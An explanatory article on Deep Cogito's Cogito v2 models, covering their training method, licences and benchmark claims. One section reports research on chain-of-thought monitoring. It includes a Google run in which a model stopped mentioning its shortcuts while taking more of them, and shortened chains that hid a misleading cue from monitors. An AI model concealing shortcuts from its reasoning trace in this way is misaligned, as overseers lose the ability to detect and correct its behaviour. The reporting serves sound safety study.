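# Drishan Arora and Cogito v2: distilling reasoning into "machine intuition"

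## Who is Drishan Arora, and what did Deep Cogito release?

Drishan Arora is a software engineer who co-founded and runs Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up that trains large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. On 31 July 2025 the company released four models under the name Cogito v2. By then developers were getting much of their progress from letting models write out long reasoning before answering, which takes time and costs money on every question. Deep Cogito said it had trained the gains from this reasoning back into its models, so that they needed less of it. The company calls the result "intuition" and regards the method as a path to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans in all domains.

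Anyone with enough hardware can download the models and test how they behave. The training is harder to examine because outsiders have few sources beyond Deep Cogito's blog posts and model cards (the notes a developer publishes with a model's files).

### Arora's career and the founding of the company

Arora previously worked at Google, where he was a senior software engineer according to SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site that cited TechCrunch. Arora says he led the language-model work for Google's generative search product, and VentureBeat attributed that claim to him in April 2025. The two descriptions are compatible, but the second relies on his own account.

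Arora's co-founder had been a product manager at Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE gave the name as Dhruv Malhotra in 2025 and as Dhruv Malrana in *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026), evidently meaning the same person. The two started the company in June 2024. The venture-capital firm Benchmark led a $13 million seed round that closed in November 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, and Benchmark's Eric Vishria joined the board. Deep Cogito stayed out of public view until 8 April 2025, when it released its first models, Cogito v1.

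### What Deep Cogito adds to other companies' models

Cogito v1 came in five sizes, with 3, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts and that determine its output. Developers use their count as a rough measure of a model's size, so "70B" means 70 billion weights.

Deep Cogito makes its models by post-training existing base models. A base model has been trained on a very large body of text and can continue a passage fluently, but it has not yet learned to follow instructions or to reason at length. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. For v1, Deep Cogito started with published base models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The file names in its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) collection on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, show that the 3B, 8B and 70B models are based on Llama and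 the other two on Qwen. VentureBeat's description of the whole series as an adaptation of Llama 3.2 was therefore incomplete.

All Cogito models are hybrid reasoning models, which let the user choose between two modes. In the standard mode, the model starts answering immediately. In the reasoning mode, it first writes a reasoning chain, in which it works towards the answer. It generates both the chain and the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a longer chain takes more time and costs more. A developer turns reasoning on with a software setting or by adding the sentence "Enable deep thinking subroutine" to the model's standing instructions. The switch is slightly unreliable. Deep Cogito warns that hybrid models can be "brittle" in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and since v2 it has forced every reasoned reply to begin with a marker that opens the chain.

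Deep Cogito claimed in its release post, *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), that each model beat the best open models of its size on most standard benchmarks, and that a small team had developed the series in about 75 days. The scores it published were good on general knowledge but weaker on mathematics. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 8B model scored 80.5% in standard mode, 12.8 points above Meta's own 8B model, according to VentureBeat. On the MATH benchmark, the same Cogito model scored 60.2% in reasoning mode, against 80.6% for a model of equal size from DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose open reasoning model R1 was the obvious comparison that year. The 70B model also trailed its DeepSeek rival on MATH, by 83.3% to 89.0%.

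At the same time, Deep Cogito said it would release models with 109, 400 and 671 billion weights in the coming weeks or months, along with improved versions of the existing five.

### The four models of Cogito v2

The larger models arrived in under four months. Two of the four v2 models are dense, which means they use every weight to produce each token. The other two are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing mechanism that selects a few of them to run for each token. Llama 4 Scout, the Meta model that Cogito's 109B is built on, has 16 experts and 109 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active at a time, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). This makes the 109B much cheaper to run than a dense model. Cogito's dense 405B model is less than four times its size but uses about 24 times as many weights for each token.

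| Model | Type | Base model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Dense | Meta's Llama, 70B | Llama 3.1 |
| 109B | MoE | Meta's Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 |
| 405B | Dense | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 |
| 671B | MoE | DeepSeek-V3-Base | MIT |

The company stated the origin of each model openly, and the models' names contain "llama" or "deepseek". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, listed the four on the day of release. Deep Cogito's model cards, both titled *Cogito v2 preview*, list DeepSeek-V3-Base and the MIT licence for the 671B, and Llama-3.1-405B and Meta's community licence for the 405B. *Cogito V2 Preview Llama 109B*, a page from OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to model hosts, identifies Scout as the base of the 109B. The card of a compressed copy, also titled *Cogito v2 preview*, lists the Llama 4 licence. The base of the 70B is the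 least precisely documented. The hosting company Featherless, in *cogito-v2-preview-llama-70B* (2025), lists a Llama 3.1 licence, which suggests a base model of that generation.

Deep Cogito describes all four models as "released under an open license for commercial use", though VentureBeat called the set "open-ish". Three of them inherit Meta's Llama terms from their base models. Those terms allow commercial use until a product reaches 700 million monthly users, at which point its owner needs a paid licence from Meta. Only the 671B model has the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

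According to their cards, the 405B and 671B models were also trained in over 30 languages and have a context length of 128,000 tokens, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Deep Cogito reported an unintended effect in Scout, which can read images as well as text. Although the company's own training contained no images, the finished model wrote a reasoning chain comparing photographs of a duck and a lion when researchers switched on its reasoning mode. They ran no visual benchmarks, so this is only anecdotal evidence that reasoning habits carry over from text to images.

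### What the company claimed in July 2025

In its release post, *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), Deep Cogito placed the 671B model "amongst the strongest open models in the world". It said that in reasoning mode the model outperformed DeepSeek's original R1 and matched the May 2025 update, with reasoning chains 60% shorter. In standard mode, it said, the model outperformed DeepSeek's V3 and matched the March 2025 update, though VentureBeat reported that Cogito beat that update. The company also claimed that its three Llama-based models significantly improved on Meta's own versions, and that the 405B was close to the best models anywhere.

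In Deep Cogito's own tests, the 671B model fell behind o3 and Claude 4 Opus, "albeit not by a lot". These were then the leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, sold without published weights. Deep Cogito acknowledged in its release post that the newest closed models were stronger than its benchmark figures alone might reflect, so the gap could be larger in use than on the benchmarks.

All these comparisons date from July 2025, and the frontier has since moved several generations. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), a November release post from the coding company Cognition, compares SWE-2.1 with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page now ranks the model 38th, down from third at its release in February 2026.

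### The plan for superintelligence

Deep Cogito cares less about these rankings than about what it thinks the models demonstrate. The company writes in its release post that building superintelligence is "fundamentally a tractable machine learning problem". It plans to develop a repeatable training recipe in which each round makes the model more capable, with no fixed ceiling on the gains. It then intends to put far more computing power into that recipe until the models exceed human performance. Arora calls this work "hill climbing", in which each model is the starting point for the next.

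Deep Cogito says every stage of the plan has to keep working when the model is smarter than the people training it. The company says it will need, for example, to supervise such systems reliably.

Cogito v2 belongs to the first step. Deep Cogito says it trained these models mainly to build the recipe and prove the concept, and that they have not yet had the computing power usually used for post-training. Across v1 and v2 it has published nine models in eight sizes, including two versions of the 70B. It is presumably counting sizes when it says "all 8 Cogito models" cost less than $3.5 million. A release on this scale can show that the recipe improves a model. Calling the problem "tractable" also assumes that the improvements continue over many rounds and at much greater expense, which only the second step would test.

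When it launched v1, Deep Cogito also promised that "all models will be open source", and it repeated the commitment in the v2 post. This is unusual for a company that says it is building superintelligence, because anyone can download and alter an open model, and its maker cannot recall it.

### From Cogito v2.1 to the present

Deep Cogito released its next model, the 671B Cogito v2.1, on 19 November 2025. In *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025), the company called it "the best open-weight LLM by a US company" and said that it used fewer tokens than other reasoning models of similar ability. It also opened a free chat site for trying the model. The company said in a footnote that v2.1, like its predecessor, started from a DeepSeek base model. The Decoder put this in the headline of its article, *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek*, and also reported that smaller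 versions were on the way.

On 26 August 2026 Deep Cogito announced a $43 million Series A round led by TQ Ventures. Other investors included Benchmark, South Park Commons and the cybersecurity company Zscaler, which is also a customer. The round brought Deep Cogito's outside funding to more than $56 million. By then its business was a platform that other companies use to develop custom models from their internal data. According to SiliconANGLE, Deep Cogito will spend the new money on this enterprise business, a larger research team and new open-source models.

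$43 million is a modest sum for a plan whose second step is to spend more on computing. SiliconANGLE compared it with the funding of two other start-ups that work on self-improving AI. Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million in May 2026, and Ineffable Intelligence had raised $1.1 billion in April. Deep Cogito would answer that its method is cheap, but the company wrote in 2025 that its models had not yet received adequate computing power. Custom models for businesses look like a way to help pay for it.

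Deep Cogito does not seem to have released a model later than Cogito v2.1. SiliconANGLE still described v2.1 as the newest in August 2026, and it is the latest in the company's collections on Hugging Face. The company made three releases in the eight months from April to November 2025, but has since gone more than a year without one. Some earlier plans have also been dropped or delayed. Cogito v2 did not include the improved versions of the 3B to 32B models that the company announced in April 2025, and the planned smaller editions of v2.1 do not appear to have been released.

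Deep Cogito has kept its promise of open release in that anyone can download the Cogito models it has launched. The models are more accurately described as open-weight than open source, because the weights are public but the post-training data is not. The European Open Source AI Index, a database that grades models on how much their makers disclose, records an MIT licence for v2.1 in its *Cogito* entry but no sources for the data Deep Cogito trained it on. (The entry contains errors, such as describing the organisation as Snowflake, an unrelated company.) Deep Cogito also lists no public datasets on its Hugging Face page. Researchers can therefore run and retrain the models, but they cannot repeat the process that produced them.

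Open weights are also of limited use to people without the hardware to run them. No provider on OpenRouter has served the 109B model since 10 February 2026, so anyone who wants it has to find another host or run it themselves.

Deep Cogito's enterprise business raises another doubt about the wording of its promise to open all the models it creates. A customer that builds a model from its own internal data would hardly want it available for public download, so in practice the promise probably now covers only the models that carry the Cogito name.

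## How is reasoning supposed to become intuition?

Deep Cogito compares its method to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The company attributes superhuman play in chess, Go and poker to a two-step loop. The program uses computation to search for a good move, and its developers then train its network on the results, so that "the next search starts closer to the goal". This description fits AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned entirely from games against itself, better than the original AlphaGo, which DeepMind first trained on moves by human players.

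### How the loop works in Go

For any board position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The probabilities are a first guess, or "prior".

Monte Carlo tree search improves on this guess by looking ahead. It runs many simulations from the current position, each following a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The search then uses the network's estimate of who will win from there to update the average value of every move along the line. At each step, a simulation adds a bonus to each move's average value and follows the move with the highest total. The bonus is larger for moves with a high prior probability and shrinks each time a move is visited. Early simulations therefore stay close to the network's guess, while later ones concentrate on moves that have turned out well. By the end,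 each move's share of the visits is usually a better guide to its strength than its prior probability.

These shares become the training target. If p(a) is the network's probability for move a and π(a) is that move's share of the visits, training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy between them:

L = −Σ π(a) log p(a)

The sum runs over all legal moves, and L is smallest when p equals π. The full loss also includes a term that trains the win estimate on the actual result of the game.

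Here is an invented position with three legal moves and a search of 100 simulations:

| Move | First probability | Visits | Share of visits | Probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.30 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The network gave A the highest probability, but the search found that B was better. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.7 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.61, or about 1.14. Training changes the score behind each probability in proportion to π − p, which is +0.4 for B, −0.3 for A and −0.1 for C. Adding exactly these amounts to the scores gives the probabilities in the last column and lowers the loss to 0.93. The next search then starts with B as the most probable option and can use more of its simulations to explore what follows B.

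After many rounds the network plays well even without searching, which is what Deep Cogito means by intuition. But search still made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. In DeepMind's 2017 tests, it had a rating of 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice.

### What language lacks

Deep Cogito treats a reasoning chain as the language model's version of this search, but acknowledges that the chain is "less structured" and that this makes the model's intuition much harder to improve.

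One difficulty is that language has no fixed set of meaningful moves. A Go board has 361 points, so a search can count how often it has tried each move. A language model chooses tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a single token is rarely a meaningful step in an argument. Such steps are usually sentences or paragraphs, which can be worded in countless ways, so two chains of reasoning almost never contain the same step for a search to count. Except in tasks such as essay writing, final answers are easier to compare. If a model attempts an arithmetic problem 100 times and gets the same number 70 times, that number can serve as a target.

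Most requests to a chatbot also lack a definite result to check against. A finished game of Go has a winner, and that result corrects the network's wrong estimates. Tests can do the same for computer programs, and known answers can do it for mathematics. Deep Cogito says it uses its method in all domains, including those with no automatic way to check answers. It likens its ways of getting better answers to writing a chain of reasoning, verifying answers and sampling several responses. Without an outside check, all of these depend on the model's own judgement. A consistent error would survive them, and training would then reinforce it.

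### The two recipes of Cogito v2

Deep Cogito trained the three Llama-based models mainly to answer better in standard mode, without a reasoning chain. It wants a model to "directly guess the results of running reasoning". An obvious method is to let a model reason about a question, discard the chain and train the model to give the resulting answer immediately. The company says in a footnote that ordinary distillation from a teacher model does not help here, because distilling without the chains "is not useful, as can be expected". It says it used a different approach but does not describe it. One hint is in the v1 release post, where Deep Cogito says it kept reasoning chains short partly because short chains are easier to distil into the weights.

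Deep Cogito says other developers' models improved in standard mode by learning habits such as backtracking, in which a model starts on one solution, runs into a problem and tries another within its answer. The company regards this as just more searching, and contrasts it with its own approach.

The recipe for the 671B model was meant to improve both modes. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward for the final answer. The model writes many chains of reasoning, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful chains more likely. For the 671B, Deep Cogito says it added "a signal for the thinking process itself during distillation", to discourage the model from "meandering" on its way to an answer. In its post on v2.1, the company called this method process supervision, in which training scores the reasoning chain as well as the final answer.

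Suppose a model solves the same problem correctly twice, once with a chain of 400 tokens and once with a chain of 1,000. A reward for the final answer alone gives each attempt 1 point, so training doesn't favour the shorter one. If the developer subtracts 0.0005 points per token, the attempts score 0.8 and 0.5, and training favours the 400-token chain.

Other researchers have published several signals of this kind. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning chain). The method from Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, scores each chain against the others written for the same problem, which in this example would give the short chain +0.5 and the long one −0.5 before weighting. ThinkPrune cuts every chain off at a fixed limit.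 With a limit of 600 tokens, the long chain would not reach its answer and would get no reward. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.

Deep Cogito has not disclosed how it scores a reasoning chain, or whether a formula, another model or a person does the scoring. VentureBeat reported only that the model "is trained on its intermediate thoughts". A simple penalty on length treats 600 tokens of repetition the same as 600 tokens spent checking the result. A method that judged each step could penalise only the repetition, and the word "meandering" suggests that Deep Cogito uses something like this.

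Deep Cogito also hasn't disclosed how many rounds of the loop it ran. This matters because the analogy with AlphaGo depends on repetition. A single round would show that reasoning can improve a model once, which is a much weaker result than showing that the improvements build on each other. Arora talks of "hill climbing", but Deep Cogito started v2.1 from a DeepSeek base model again, not from the finished v2. Any gains from v2 must therefore have reached v2.1 in another way, such as through training data that v2 wrote.

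### How much of this is new?

The basic loop is at least eight years older than Cogito v2, although Deep Cogito calls its approach "a novel scaling paradigm". Anthony, Tian and Barber published it in 2017 as "expert iteration", in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They trained a fast neural network to imitate a slow tree search in the board game Hex, then used the improved network to guide the next search. They also made the comparison with intuition, since their title alludes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

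Yu and colleagues at Meta applied a similar idea to language models in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). They had a model answer questions using slow methods, then trained it to produce the results directly. In several cases, they kept only the answers that repeated attempts agreed on. The training worked for some methods, such as having the model rephrase a question before answering it, but worked poorly for step-by-step reasoning on math word problems, where the model still needed to write out its working.

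That failure is consistent with Deep Cogito's footnote about ordinary distillation. It also makes the undisclosed replacement the most interesting part of the Llama recipe. If Deep Cogito found a reliable way to train step-by-step reasoning into direct answers, it solved a problem that Yu and colleagues could not. Better scores in standard mode alone would not show this, because ordinary post-training on good data can also raise them.

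The idea behind the 671B recipe also has precedents. Moonshot described its reward for shorter reasoning chains in January 2025, six months before Cogito v2. Since then, several groups have trained models on their own output to shorten their reasoning. *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) presents an iterative form of this self-distillation and cites another, CRISP. Researchers have also studied the risks, as in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026). They released their code, training logs and main trained models, so others can repeat the work, which is not possible with Cogito.

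Deep Cogito's claim to novelty therefore depends on details it has kept private. It may also have been early in applying such a loop to models as large as 405 and 671 billion weights, but that would differ from earlier work only in scale.

### Is the method an "alignment strategy"?

In April 2025 Deep Cogito described iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) as "an alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. The name IDA comes from work by the researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed it as a way to solve that problem.

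Christiano's version starts with a person whose judgement we trust. An AI assistant first learns to imitate that person on simple questions. The person then takes on a harder question by splitting it into parts, giving the parts to copies of the assistant and combining their answers. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies can do more together than either could alone. In the distillation step, a new assistant learns to reproduce the team's answers with less work. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats.

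Amplification here is meant to keep the overseer more capable than the system in training. The new assistant may become more capable than the unaided person, but the team it learns from includes that person and should be more capable still. In 2017, Christiano also compared this with AlphaGo Zero, with the amplified team replacing the tree search. His proposal requires a team of trustworthy assistants to remain trustworthy as a whole and distillation to introduce no new aims, both of which are difficult to ensure. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the training process in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), but only on small algorithmic problems, so it remained unclear whether either condition would hold for a powerful system.

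Deep Cogito kept the alternation of the two steps but left out the person's role. It amplifies the model by having it do more computation, and describes no human who splits up questions or judges the combined answers. Some human input remains, since Deep Cogito includes "human data generation" in its training costs, but it does not say what that data was for.

The two proposals also use the word "overseer" differently. Deep Cogito mainly treats the overseer as a limit on capability. It argues that a small model cannot surpass the larger model it learns from, and that models trained on human-curated data remain limited by human intellect. Its loop is supposed to make capability depend more on computing power and less on the original overseer. Christiano also wanted systems to exceed unaided human ability, but his overseer was there to make sure they still did what people intended.

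The claim that a training signal has no human ceiling is therefore about capability. It would support a claim about alignment only if the amplified model also had better aims, which more computation does not ensure. If a model tends to flatter its users, it may well do so in most of 100 sampled answers, and training on the most common answer would strengthen the habit. A separate check for flattery might prevent this, but Deep Cogito has not described one.

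Deep Cogito no longer uses the word "alignment" in its v2 and v2.1 posts. In the v2 post, it lists reliable supervision of smarter-than-human systems among the things it needs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that IDA already provides it. None of the company's three release posts describes a method of supervision, and it does not appear to have published one elsewhere.

### What training on reasoning could cost

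Reasoning chains are useful for safety because people or other AI systems can read them for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a promising but fragile opportunity. They argued that monitoring can work because today's models often write down their reasoning, and have to do so on sufficiently hard tasks, since they can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps without using the text as working memory.

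The Llama recipe could weaken the first reason. It is meant to let a model skip the chain of thought on tasks that used to require one, and Korbak and colleagues warn that fewer tasks will require visible reasoning as models do more of it internally. If the recipe works as Deep Cogito hopes, a monitor will have less to read. The user can still switch reasoning on, but the model may then depend less on the reasoning it writes.

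The 671B recipe keeps the reasoning chain and trains on it directly. Korbak and colleagues count shortening chains as a form of process supervision, and they warn that such training might make a chain less faithful to how the model reached its decision. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by OpenAI researchers, also lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitoring to become less effective.

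In a LessWrong discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, one participant recalled that the safety community had once preferred process supervision to rewarding outcomes alone. Another said that many people at OpenAI had wanted to avoid it so as not to put training pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues think process supervision could teach models to reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They also think a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability.

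The best direct evidence on shorter chains is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used the length signals described above to train three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They measured faithfulness by how much a model's chain helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. In one setting it rose slightly, even though the chains were 65% shorter.

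They also tested whether a monitor reading only the chain could detect when a misleading cue had changed the answer. It could still detect flattery of the user in chains up to 70% shorter. Medical questions were harder. The researchers added sentences such as "Most frequently, doctors diagnose this as D", where D was wrong. Under the tightest length limit, the monitor's score fell by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all three models, and in one case from 0.87 to 0.62. In some of the shortened chains, the model argued for the wrong answer on clinical grounds and never mentioned the cue.

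It is hard to say where Cogito would fall in this range. The loss on medical questions depended on how much training had shortened a model's chains from their earlier length. Deep Cogito's 60% figure compares its model with DeepSeek's, so it does not measure that change. The three small models also learned through reinforcement learning, whereas Deep Cogito says it applied its signal during distillation.

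Google has reported a more worrying result from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run put direct pressure on the written reasoning, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Language about shortcuts fell by 61% in Google's run while signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so the model had learned to mention shortcuts less without taking fewer. Deep Cogito's signal, as the company describes it, discourages wandering and does not target any particular admission. This probably makes concealment less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model under pressure to be brief may omit anything the answer doesn't need, including the fact that it took a shortcut. If another model scores the chains, it might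 also mark down admissions of cheating because they look like poor reasoning. Nobody appears to have tested a Cogito model for either effect.

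## Are the reasoning chains shorter, and is accuracy kept?

Deep Cogito published two versions of its claim about shorter reasoning chains. In the summary at the top of its v2 release post, the company says "the Cogito models" have reasoning chains 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, which came out in January 2025. Further down, it makes the claim only for the 671B model and compares it with R1 0528, DeepSeek's update of 28 May 2025. Arora used the first version in an X thread quoted by VentureBeat. The company also says the 671B model was more accurate than the original R1 and matched R1 0528.

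### Which R1?

The choice of baseline matters because R1 0528 reasons at greater length than the original R1. Artificial Analysis runs the same seven tests on models from many developers. According to its *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025), R1 used 71 million tokens to complete them and R1 0528 used 99 million. DeepSeek reported a wider gap on AIME 2025, a competition exam for American high-school students. According to VentureBeat, DeepSeek's figures were 12,000 tokens per question for R1 and 23,000 for R1 0528.

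If either ratio carried over to Deep Cogito's tests, each version of the claim would imply a very different figure for the other baseline:

| Token counts used | If 60% shorter than R1 0528 | If 60% shorter than R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, seven tests | 44% shorter than R1 | 71% shorter than R1 0528 |
| DeepSeek, AIME 2025 | 23% shorter than R1 | 79% shorter than R1 0528 |

This is only an illustration, since Deep Cogito ran its own tests and does not say which ones produced the 60%. Token counts vary a lot with the test set. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528 (May '25) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives only 49 million tokens for R1 0528 on a later set of ten tests, counting each question once. Still, both versions of the claim can be exactly true only if the two DeepSeek models wrote equally long chains on Deep Cogito's tests, which seems unlikely. The comparison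 with R1 0528 is the more modest claim, and probably the better one to judge the company by, because it names the exact model.

Deep Cogito also doesn't say how it averaged the results for v2. If Cogito wrote 100 tokens on an easy question where R1 0528 wrote 500, and 9,000 on a hard one where R1 0528 wrote 10,000, it would save 80% and 10%. Averaging those two percentages gives a saving of 45%, but comparing total tokens, 9,100 against 10,500, gives 13%.

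### The scores for v2

Deep Cogito published the 671B's benchmark scores as two chart images, one for each mode. Neither its release post nor its model card gives the numbers in text, and there seems to be no reliable written copy. The claim of equal accuracy therefore rests on the company's own charts and summary.

Citing what it called internal benchmarks, VentureBeat reported that the 671B in reasoning mode matched R1 0528 on general knowledge and multilingual questions and did better on strategy and logical deduction. The tests it named were MMLU, GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MGSM (some of those problems in other languages). These tests are easy for models of this class, so a tie on them is weak evidence that shorter chains preserve accuracy on hard problems. VentureBeat also listed Qwen1.5-72B, a model from early 2024, among the 671B's peers. This is probably a mistake, since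 Deep Cogito compared its model with the latest from Qwen.

The company warned that standard benchmarks sometimes differ from its internal evaluations. It said its models did consistently well against most open models in those evaluations, but its post included no internal results.

In VentureBeat's best example of short reasoning, a user asks whether a train traveling at 80 mph can cover 240 miles in less than two and a half hours. Cogito's 671B model divided 240 by 80, got three hours and correctly answered no, using fewer than 100 tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 used more than 200 to reach the same answer. This is an anecdote from Deep Cogito's own testing, and the problem takes a single division. It shows that R1 can use more tokens than it needs on a simple problem, but it is little evidence of how Cogito would handle one that needs 10,000 tokens.

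### Token counts for v2.1

Deep Cogito released a chart of token use with v2.1. According to The Decoder's reading of it, v2.1 used an average of 4,894 tokens per benchmark item, the fewest of any model shown. That was 47% fewer than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used the most, at 9,178.

The average covers all the benchmarks, and Deep Cogito says it used the same test set-up for every model. It ran each AIME problem 32 times, each GPQA Diamond question (graduate-level science) eight times, each MATH-500 problem three times and the other tests once. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the score from a single run could vary a lot, but the repeats make it fairly stable.

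On SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, Deep Cogito limited each model call to 16,384 output tokens. It doubled the limit for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B, which had exceeded the original limit too often for a usable comparison. Because the limit cuts off the longest outputs, it could have narrowed the differences in length and lowered the scores of models that write more.

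The hosting company Together AI advertises on its *Cogito v2.1 671B* page that the model's reasoning chains are 60% shorter than DeepSeek R1's "with equal accuracy", apparently repeating the v2 claim for the newer model. The token chart gives some reason to doubt the 60% figure. Artificial Analysis found in May 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro used 30% more tokens than R1 0528. If the same ratio held on Deep Cogito's tests, R1 0528 would average about 7,100 tokens and v2.1 would use about 31% fewer, far short of the advertised 60%. This estimate is rough, because ratios between models change from test to test and the two companies may have tested different versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

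Together AI also calls 4,894 the lowest average "among all frontier models". Deep Cogito's claim was narrower, covering only reasoning models "of similar capabilities".

### What Artificial Analysis found

Artificial Analysis tested v2.1 independently. Its *Cogito v2.1* page now lists the model's size and licence but no scores, so the Artificial Analysis scores for v2.1 in the table below come from two comparison sites that use its data. LLMBase's *Cogito v2.1 (Reasoning) vs Qwen3 Next 80B A3B (Reasoning)* and Design for Online's *Deep Cogito* list the same value for each score. The scores for DeepSeek's model come from LLMBase's *R1 0528* page. The first column of results is from Together AI's page and presumably shows Deep Cogito's own measurements, since it covers the same tests.

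| Benchmark | v2.1, Together AI's page | v2.1, Artificial Analysis | R1 0528, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.7% | 76.8% | 81.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 84.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Not given | 11.0% | 14.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Not given | 68.8% | 77.0% |
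| SciCode (scientific programming) | Not given | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | Not given | 46.3% | 39.6% |
| Long-context reasoning | Not given | 21.7% | 54.7% |

On these figures, v2.1 ties with R1 0528 on knowledge and follows instructions better, but trails it by three to eight points on mathematics, science, expert questions and general programming. Deep Cogito had claimed that the earlier v2 already matched R1 0528. Artificial Analysis does not appear to have tested v2, but its successor should be at least as good, so v2.1's results are indirect evidence against that claim.

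The original R1 is a closer match. Artificial Analysis reported that the May update added about 10 points on GPQA Diamond, 15 on LiveCodeBench and 6 on Humanity's Last Exam. Subtracting those gains gives the original scores of roughly 71%, 62% and 9%, so v2.1 falls between the two DeepSeek models on all three benchmarks.

The long-context result may have more to do with hosting than with the model. Together AI's page lists the context length as 128K in its description but 32K in its specifications. With a 32K limit, the model could not have processed very long documents in full.

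The two scores for v2.1 differ most on AIME 2025, where the gap is 17 points, or about five of the exam's 30 problems. Differences in prompts, output limits or the marking of answers could contribute. DeepSeek's model has a similar gap, with 87.5% reported by DeepSeek and 76.0% measured by Artificial Analysis. Cogito leads DeepSeek's model by two points on the developers' figures but trails it by about three on Artificial Analysis's. The independent comparison is the better guide because one organisation tested both models.

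There seems to be no independent count of v2.1's reasoning tokens. LLMBase lists a wait of about 27 seconds before the model begins its answer, but that figure is evidently based on a default of 2,000 reasoning tokens. At the listed speed of 73.8 tokens per second, the wait works out at almost exactly 2,000 tokens, and the same calculation for the Qwen model beside it also gives 2,000.

### Why a chain might be short

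Even if the 60% figure were confirmed, we still wouldn't know why the chains are shorter. Deep Cogito attributes this to better intuition. The model could also have learned to write less, by checking its work less often or using fewer words for the same steps. Or most of the reduction could come from easy questions, where the older model used more tokens than it needed.

Together AI's page gives the second explanation some support, saying that Cogito's training "explicitly rewards shorter, more efficient reasoning paths". Deep Cogito's own posts do not say that length itself was rewarded. Together AI, which hosts the model, may have had more information from the company or may have paraphrased loosely. If its description is right, the training directly rewarded short chains, so their shortness is weak evidence of anything else.

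Nous Research's 2025 study *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* shows how much writing style alone can shorten reasoning chains, though it did not test Cogito. Nous Research, which develops open models, gave many models five trivial knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a small set of logic puzzles, with five attempts at each. In one problem, the crops of six apple trees form an arithmetic sequence totalling 990 apples, and the fullest tree has twice as many as the emptiest. R1 0528 wrote an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens to find the largest crop, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b wrote 268, or 91% fewer. Both models correctly answered 220 in the examples Nous Research published.

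Both models set the problem up in the same way, with a first term and a common difference. The smaller count came from clipped phrases, little formatting and far less rechecking once gpt-oss-120b had the answer. So a model can cut its reasoning by much more than 60% on a problem like this without finding a better route to the solution. (Nous Research was unsure how the service it used had interpreted gpt-oss-120b's reasoning-effort setting, so the exact count may not be typical.)

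The study also found that open-weight models used about three times as many tokens as closed ones on the knowledge questions, but less than twice as many on mathematics and logic. When asked which continent Brazil is on, R1 0528 generated reasoning about whether the user had a school assignment and whether to mention the southern hemisphere. A developer could remove much of this reasoning without making the model better at hard problems. Deep Cogito's v2.1 average includes tests of plain factual recall, and the company has not published token counts for each test in text.

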